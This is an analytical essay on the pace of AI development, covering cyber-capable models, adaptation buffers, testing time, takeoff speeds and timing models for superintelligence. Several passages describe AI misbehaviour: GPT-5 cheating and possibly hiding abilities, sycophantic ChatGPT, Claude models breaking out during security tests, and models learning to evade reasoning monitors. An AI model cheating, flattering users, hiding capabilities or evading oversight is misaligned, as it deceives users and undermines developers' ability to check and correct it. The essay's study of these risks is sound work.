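Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source projects, which suggests that how quickly defenders adapt matters a great deal. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies being able to change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a formal reporting process. The comparison is rough because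 the companies may have picked easy flaws, but it shows that finding flaws quickly does not have to create a long backlog.

### How much the head start was worth

On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. eWeek reports that a US directive then forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, though a later version is now generally available.

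Two days after the launch, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up from earlier models, but in a field where AI was already improving rapidly.

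Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published at 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves maintainers time.

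A model seven months ahead of the trend is also a surprise, so this comparison can't separate the effects of surprise from those of speed. Defenders who had planned for steady improvement had less time than they expected. If they had known about the same jump a year in advance, they might have recruited reviewers and maintainers before the reports arrived.

Attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI helped defenders find. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that the company identified as found with AI tools. VulnCheck credits 442 of those flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two of them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that advanced AI is, for now, more likely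 to help defenders.

I think that is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, but these are mostly flaws that defenders found and reported. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to tell anyone, and defenders who discover it later may never learn that AI was involved. We also can't tell from the low figures what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

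### Adaptation buffers

Project Glasswing tried to use what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues against trying to permanently stop dangerous models from spreading. Building the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. She says that what needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. To stop the spread, authorities could at first watch a few large computing centers, but would eventually have to watch almost everyone with a good computer. She therefore wants to lengthen the buffer,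 the time before a new ability becomes widely available, and make good use of it. Companies can lengthen it by delaying wide access, and researchers by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier.

Speed can do harm of its own by shortening the buffer. If a capability takes 24 months to spread and hospitals need 18 months to prepare, they will be ready in time. If it spreads in 12 months and preparation still takes 18, the hospitals are exposed for six months, even though the capability is no more dangerous. If preparation takes five years, the hospitals are exposed at either speed, but the slower spread shortens the exposure from four years to three.

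Organizations typically take 87 days to install patches for flaws under attack, which is longer than the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. Even if every patch had been ready on the first day, many organizations would not have installed them in time. Defenders may have had more than nine weeks, because Fable 5 had safeguards. Their time runs out when attackers can get the same help without those safeguards.

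Biological risks need a longer buffer. Toner, who notes that she is not a biosecurity expert, gives as examples of preparations screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and other protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. A software company can patch a million computers overnight, but masks have to be manufactured and vaccines have to go through trials. Delaying by two years might achieve a lot if governments spent the time making these preparations, though two months would achieve little.

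In biology, some defenses work against many threats at once. A mask can filter a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, and Toner favors research on a universal flu vaccine and on drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can start on these without knowing exactly what AI will make possible. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make them.

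Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better tools to eventually favor defenders in software, but whether the same is true in biology is an open question. They list attacks with pathogens among the cases they had yet to analyze. Their result depends on defenders eventually being able to cover nearly every line of attack, and it's hard to say what such coverage would mean for diseases.

Preparing for a capability is different from slowing its spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. In the backlog model, this means raising k rather than lowering r. Toner's strategy needs both delay and adaptation, because delay only gives people time to adapt.

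### Who gets the time, and how long it lasts

Extra time does little for defenders who can't use it. At the pace of mid-2026, another year would have brought about 1,200 more open-source patches, but Anthropic's reports of flaws would have arrived more than six times as fast as the patches. Anthropic provided $100 million in free use of its model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. AI can help write patches as well as find flaws, but if the main shortage is of people to check reports and repair code, more of the money should probably have gone to them.

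In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but moves the work of reviewing to the maintainers, who may have the least time to spare.

Restricted access also leaves some defenders out. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Glasswing limits the model to a few major technology companies. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that one company with limited staff and money will overlook things. If it misses a flaw in software that runs a hospital or power grid, the harm will fall on people who had no say in the decision.

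This is a fair objection, but an organization can benefit from the model without having access to it. A hospital gets the repaired version of Firefox like everyone else. But it doesn't get this help with software written only for that hospital, or with patches its staff have no time to install. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it introduced three levels of access that qualifying security professionals can apply for.

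Outsiders can't easily judge how well the partners used their head start. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, since a detailed description of an unpatched flaw also helps attackers. The usual practice is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. This explains much of the secrecy in May, but not why the ledger and the dashboard still didn't match in November.

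Rivals can also end the buffer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in the same kinds of tests, so it was only four or five months behind Mythos Preview. If AISLE is right about the smaller models, some attackers could already find many of the same flaws, and restricting Mythos Preview mainly delayed attackers' access to its ability to exploit those flaws.

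A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but once anyone can download a model's files, nobody can recall it. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes such downloadable models much better at hacking. The capability would become widely available almost as soon as it appeared, so defenders would have to rely on the preparations they had already made.

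## Does a fast rollout leave too little time to find faults and supervise AI?

Hospitals can prepare for a dangerous capability only if they know what is coming. Many faults in a new technology surprise even its builders. Some show up in tests, and others only when the public uses it. Whether a slower rollout reduces the harm depends largely on how people find the fault and whether they can still undo the damage by then.

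### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for waiting. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but it may turn out to do serious harm, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. People learn this at the same rate however many industries use it.

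An industry should switch once

gain from switching this year > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm appears if so, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is its total future loss if it is stuck. In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Industries where the harm would be mildest switch first, and the last ones switch after about 40 years.

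If the possible harm is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. In an industry where the harm would be twice the value of what the technology produces, the formula gives a wait of about 29 years before switching if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and about 37 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The wait is longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its benefits keep growing for a long time, a few years' delay gives up only a small share of them. Where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

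These timetables depend on rough guesses about the inputs, so they are little help in deciding how many years AI's rollout should take. The more useful conclusion is that companies will adopt AI too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people learn about AI's harms just by waiting. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so people learn nothing in that period if nobody uses it.

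Suppose using AI everywhere brings benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 35% chance that it also causes harm of 30 a year. The table shows the average result over two years under several plans, ignoring discounting.

| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never use AI | 0 |
| Use it everywhere, and stop after a year if it proves harmful | +6 |
| Use it everywhere, with no way to stop | −1 |
| Use it at half scale with no way to cut back, then expand if no harm appears | +1 |
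| Spend a year on laboratory tests that catch half of all harms, then use it everywhere if they find nothing | +3 |

If people can stop using AI, the best plan is to use it everywhere immediately. The first year does slightly more harm than good on average, but it shows whether AI is harmful. If they can't stop, immediate use everywhere is the worst plan and laboratory testing is the best. But if laboratory tests can't detect the harm, people learn nothing by waiting a year.

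Many of AI's possible harms may be hard to study in a laboratory. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. A school can test whether a chatbot answers questions correctly, but it can't test in advance how homework will change once every student has one.

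Both sides' arguments support starting small when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people could learn about the risks from early use in a few industries. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

*Technology Speed Limits* combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In its model, the regulator doesn't know everything the company knows, and the company may care too little about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can spread in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator loses nothing if the company stays below the cap, because the company goes slower only when it expects to learn something worth waiting for.

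### CrowdStrike, Cruise and Waymo

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers that ran its software. A fault in the update made them crash, and many could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights as a result.

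CrowdStrike's faulty update is an unusually clear case of harm from speed, because the company could have sent the same update to the same machines with far less damage. The fault showed up within minutes, so if CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Trying the update on a single real computer would also have revealed the fault. The company already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent smaller updates like this one to everyone at once so that customers could detect new attacks quickly. It has since begun to release these in stages too.

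Rarer faults take longer to find. Suppose a fault in a driverless car causes one serious accident every 10 million miles, and engineers take ten weeks to fix it after the first accident. A fleet that drives a million miles a week will have its first accident after about ten weeks, and on average one more before the fix is ready. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will go almost two years before its first accident, and then have on average 0.1 more. The smaller fleet has about 1.1 accidents instead of 2. But if the company takes its cars off the road after the first accident, both fleets have one, and the speed of expansion makes no difference to the number of accidents.

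Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a fault of roughly this kind. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later estimated that its software would cause a similar accident once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise stopped operating all its driverless cars, and General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year.

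Cruise had been expanding quickly, and people often contrast it with Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project. Two months before the accident, California had allowed both companies to run paid taxis in San Francisco at all hours. By then Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides in Phoenix for almost three years, while Cruise was starting service in several cities months apart.

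But Cruise and Waymo differed in more than speed. Waymo had started years earlier and used different sensors and software. Cruise lost its permits partly because it did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. It was also unlucky, since the accident began with another driver's mistake. A slower expansion might have left more time to imagine such a case, but nobody can tell from this comparison whether it would have.

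Waymo has missed faults too. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes, because both ran software that misjudged which way the truck would move. In 2025, after five years of public service, Waymo recalled its software because cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. Years of careful driving do not reveal every fault, which supports Gans's point that some lessons come only from use in new places.

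### How fast frontier AI is improving

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, also need time to find faults before the next system arrives. How much time they have depends on how fast AI is improving, and measures of that speed differ.

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, analyzed the data from 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

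A month earlier, in October 2026, Google DeepMind had described a much steadier pace, with its internal index of AI capability rising at a constant rate, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief said that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

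Both companies' data could be right, because pretraining loss and capability are different things. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss therefore did not reflect most of the progress in those years, and its sudden fall may exaggerate the recent acceleration.

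The fall could also reflect a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. A company could do that without permanently working faster. METR has since offered another explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no break in trend, perhaps because models differ in how well they use long answers.

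A smaller acceleration has better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. It estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

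nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different account of the doubling. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was only adopting the same method later, its acceleration says little about AI speeding up research, and it need not happen again. Testers have to cope with a doubled pace on either account. The disagreement is about whether they should expect it to double again soon.

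### Time to test a new model

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. The two-month delay suggests that a week can be too short, though two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

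Testers can also learn to find more faults in the time they have. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this revealed many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. The report also warns that extending the approach will take considerable work as models rapidly become more capable.

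By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Part of this difficulty comes from how capable the models are, not how fast they improved. A tester can write a ten-minute programming task in an afternoon, but a task that takes a skilled person two weeks needs far more preparation, and somebody has to spend two weeks on it to provide a comparison. Slower progress would give testers more time to build such tasks, but the tasks would be just as long.

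Some people therefore want a compulsory wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Governments have a harder timing problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on early evidence may turn out to be useless or harmful, but strong evidence may come only after the harm has happened. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. *Radical Optionality* argues that the problem justifies building the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

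Speed makes the dilemma worse when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive, as it does with a slow-acting chemical. If a careful study of how people misuse a model takes 18 months and a company releases a new model every year, the results describe a model one or two generations old. If the company releases one every three months, the results describe a model six generations old. The study is still useful if people misuse the new model in the same way.

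The best-known incident reports from AI developers do not name time pressure as a cause, though one might expect them to mention it if haste had caused many of AI's failures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had not tested specifically for this. A few months later, xAI blamed a faulty code change for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models during security tests describes reckless behavior by the models and a configuration error that connected them to the internet.

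This is weak evidence that time pressure played no part, because companies have little reason to admit that they rushed. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. More time would have helped only if the company had used it to follow up the testers' doubts.

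### When code arrives faster than people can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed program changes that colleagues normally review.

After ten months, pull requests per developer had doubled. The total had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company responded to the increase.

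| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a quick repair. These results don't fit a simple account in which overloaded reviewers let more bad code through. The company seems to have increased its review capacity almost as fast as its output by automating both.

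That is evidence against the idea that a fast rollout leaves too little time to find faults, but it does not show that supervision is as good as before. Developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and fewer people now read the code, so more problems may go unnoticed. He and his colleagues caution that their measures miss incidents, unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain, so they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects, and there was no slower company to compare it with.

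*Agentic Code Review* cites much worse figures, in which incidents per pull request more than tripled and 31% more pull requests went through with no review. It notes that the data come from companies that sell tools for this market and so have a reason to emphasize the problem. I trust the academic study more, but it covers only one company and could not measure harm that builds up slowly.

### Learning from weaker systems

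People have argued for years about whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn to control it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a "takeoff". A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People could try a response, see it fail and try another during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they could rely only on what they had already prepared.

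Bostrom wrote the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does much of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Takeoff then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as optimization power.

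Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans went to the Moon. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that people would already be using a slightly weaker version to make money before any transformative AI arrived. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Even that "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so the two disagreed more about how abruptly change would come than about whether it would be fast.

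Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast one small part of this dispute, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because he also thought it unlikely.

Gradual progress matters because people can learn from each generation of AI about the next. If researchers need six months to understand a model's faults, they can study eight generations one after another in four years but only two in one year. OpenAI relies on this in its case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, and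 gives developers experience with systems in real use. This argument is close to Gans's learning by use. It also implies that holding models back could make things worse if the public then met several years of progress at once.

Frequent releases keep the steps small only if AI doesn't improve much between them. Even then, a model can improve slightly on one measure and greatly on another. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's loss data that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer could therefore see the loss fall smoothly and still be surprised by what the next model can do.

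Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the lessons may stop applying when people most need them. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that some of the worst problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. A weak system whose goals differ from its developers' may behave well because it would gain nothing by misbehaving. A much stronger one might work out that misbehaving could succeed. People can also correct a weak system by checking its answers, but this stops working once they can't understand the answers. If the first serious failure of a strong system is a disaster, nobody gets to learn from it and try again.

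Those who expect a gradual takeoff answer that there will be intermediate systems, strong enough to attempt something harmful but weak enough for people to catch. Researchers could study these attempts and use trusted weaker systems to monitor stronger ones. METR did an early version of this monitoring when it tested GPT-5, using AI to read the model's reasoning. But that method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. It could fail on a later model that reasons in some other way or learns what its monitors look for.

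The value of going slower therefore depends partly on whether such in-between systems exist, because a slower takeoff would give researchers longer to study them before anything stronger arrives. If they don't exist, extra years with weaker systems would help only as far as people could predict the dangers of stronger ones.

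## When does going slower do more harm?

Taking extra years to study AI leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts, like the risk of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as turning on the first AI system that is far more capable than people. Delay adds to a state risk, and it reduces a step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

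### Waiting and the risks it adds

If a state risk is 1% a year, the chance of disaster is about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50. Suppose a transition to very powerful AI has a step risk of 10%, and getting through it safely would end the state risk. Going ahead now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting 10 years leaves a 90.4% chance of reaching the transition, so the delay raises the chance of survival only if it cuts the step risk from 10% to below about 0.5%. If the step risk starts at 30%, cutting it to below about 22.6% is enough.

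Whether going slower does more harm depends heavily on the state risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait adds only about 1% of risk, and it reduces the total risk if it lowers a 10% step risk to below 9.1%.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this trade-off into a rule. People should keep waiting as long as the chance of a safe transition grows by a larger percentage each year than the state risk. If the state risk is 1% a year and the chance of success is 90%, safety work would have to raise that chance by at least 0.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational, and worried that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept even more.

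AI can create both step risks, such as launching a system that might escape control, and state risks, such as living in a world where anyone can download a model that helps make pathogens. Pausing AI development in such a world would prolong the danger if more advanced AI could have reduced it.

### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology therefore adds

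yearly risk at that level × years spent there

to the total. If the world has to cross a stretch of technology where the risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of disaster is about 18% if the crossing takes 40 years and 9.5% if it takes 20. Going faster can make next year more dangerous, because risky inventions arrive sooner, and still lower the total. Stopping forever is the worst choice, since any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty.

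But disaster may take a long time to become likely. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster takes almost 700 years to reach one half. A two-year pause adds only about 0.2 percentage points, so the argument against stopping forever is a weak argument against a pause.

The first model gives no reason to expect the yearly risk to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their main example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead overnight raises that chance by only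 about 0.7 percentage points.

The result holds only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Otherwise, the yearly risk never falls far enough for anyone to survive in the long run, at any speed. Governments also have to respond sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research arguing that governments are far from doing so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI running the world might underestimate the risk and never pay for the safety measures if its values became fixed before anyone realized that growth was dangerous.

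A more serious limitation is that all technology has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety improves with time, regardless of what happens to technology. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. In the backlog model, this means r rises while k stays the same. People who want to pace AI worry about this case, in which one technology advances faster than the rest.

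The risk also has to come mainly from states. For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed could either raise or lower the total risk. They assume that the yearly step risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years the same progress takes, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as when each new technology carries the same risk whether it comes alone or alongside others. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Speed does harm here only if ζ is above 1, which makes the yearly risk convex in speed, the same condition as in the economics of adjustment.

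In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy makes it more likely that speed also reduces step risk, partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. They accept that this is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Their slides for a January 2025 talk list building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of a step risk. The theory therefore gives no clear answer about how speed affects the danger that worries many supporters of pacing.

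The table combines the two kinds of risk. It assumes a state risk of 0.1% a year and a step risk of 4% if the transition takes 40 years. (It simply adds the risks together, which is close enough for small numbers.)

| Years taken | State risk | Step risk if ζ is 2 | Total if ζ is 2 | Total if ζ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| 40 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
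| 80 | 8% | 2% | 10% | 12% |

If step risk is convex, the safest transition takes about 40 years, and going faster or slower is worse. Otherwise, faster is always safer. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on that version, goes further, claiming that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That doesn't follow, because a safest speed above zero could still be well below AI's current speed, and nobody has measured ζ for AI.

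### Where Bostrom would put a delay

In 2014 Bostrom thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, a big reason was that he judged the risks of remaining without advanced AI (state risks) to be low compared with the risk of the transition to it (step risk). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sounds much more impatient. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

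Much of the difference arises because Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive. For them, ordinary death is a state risk of about 2.5% a year. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching at once gives people longer lives on average than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

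But waiting may be better than either. From Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, it follows that people should wait until the risk of disaster has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is down to about 19%. The table shows how long that takes for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

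| Initial risk of disaster | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if the work achieves a lot quickly. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a rate between these extremes. Bostrom's refinements change the numbers but usually leave the waits fairly short. For example, caring less about the distant future generally lengthens them, and expecting a much better life after the launch shortens them. Someone who is old or sick also gains more from an early launch than someone who is young and healthy.

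The case for accepting a 19% chance of killing everyone depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait under the formula would last until the risk was about 6%. Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, and the state risk to humanity is 0.1% a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years under Binder's rule, until that risk is below 1%, compared with eight months under Bostrom's formula.

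Bostrom says in the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyze this second aim too but set it aside. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, accuses him of arguing for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper thought the calculation left out almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote it in favor of speed anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out what it implies. That is a fair defense, but it means that nobody should take the short waits as advice.

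Bostrom's advice on when to delay, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", may be more useful than his numbers. He separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI roughly as capable as people) exists from any pause between then and its full deployment. Once researchers have the system, they can test it directly instead of guessing what it will be like, and they can use it to help with safety work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In his scenarios, the best pause usually comes once AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, it is best to go faster before AGI to reach this period sooner.

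Bostrom assumes a timetable for safety progress and has no data to support it. If a system is too dangerous to test, or can hide its faults, the burst of progress may never come. A late pause would also do little for workers, courts and hospitals, which have to adapt to the weaker systems that arrive before it. Bostrom's model includes deaths and the risk of catastrophe, but not the difficulties of adjustment. Somebody would also have to hold the system back just when competitors had the most to gain from releasing their own.

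### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths for each day of waiting, or about 62 million a year. This includes deaths from every cause, so a year's delay means 62 million more deaths only if a successful launch would stop all deaths at once. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Treatments invented by a superintelligence could face some of the same obstacles. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

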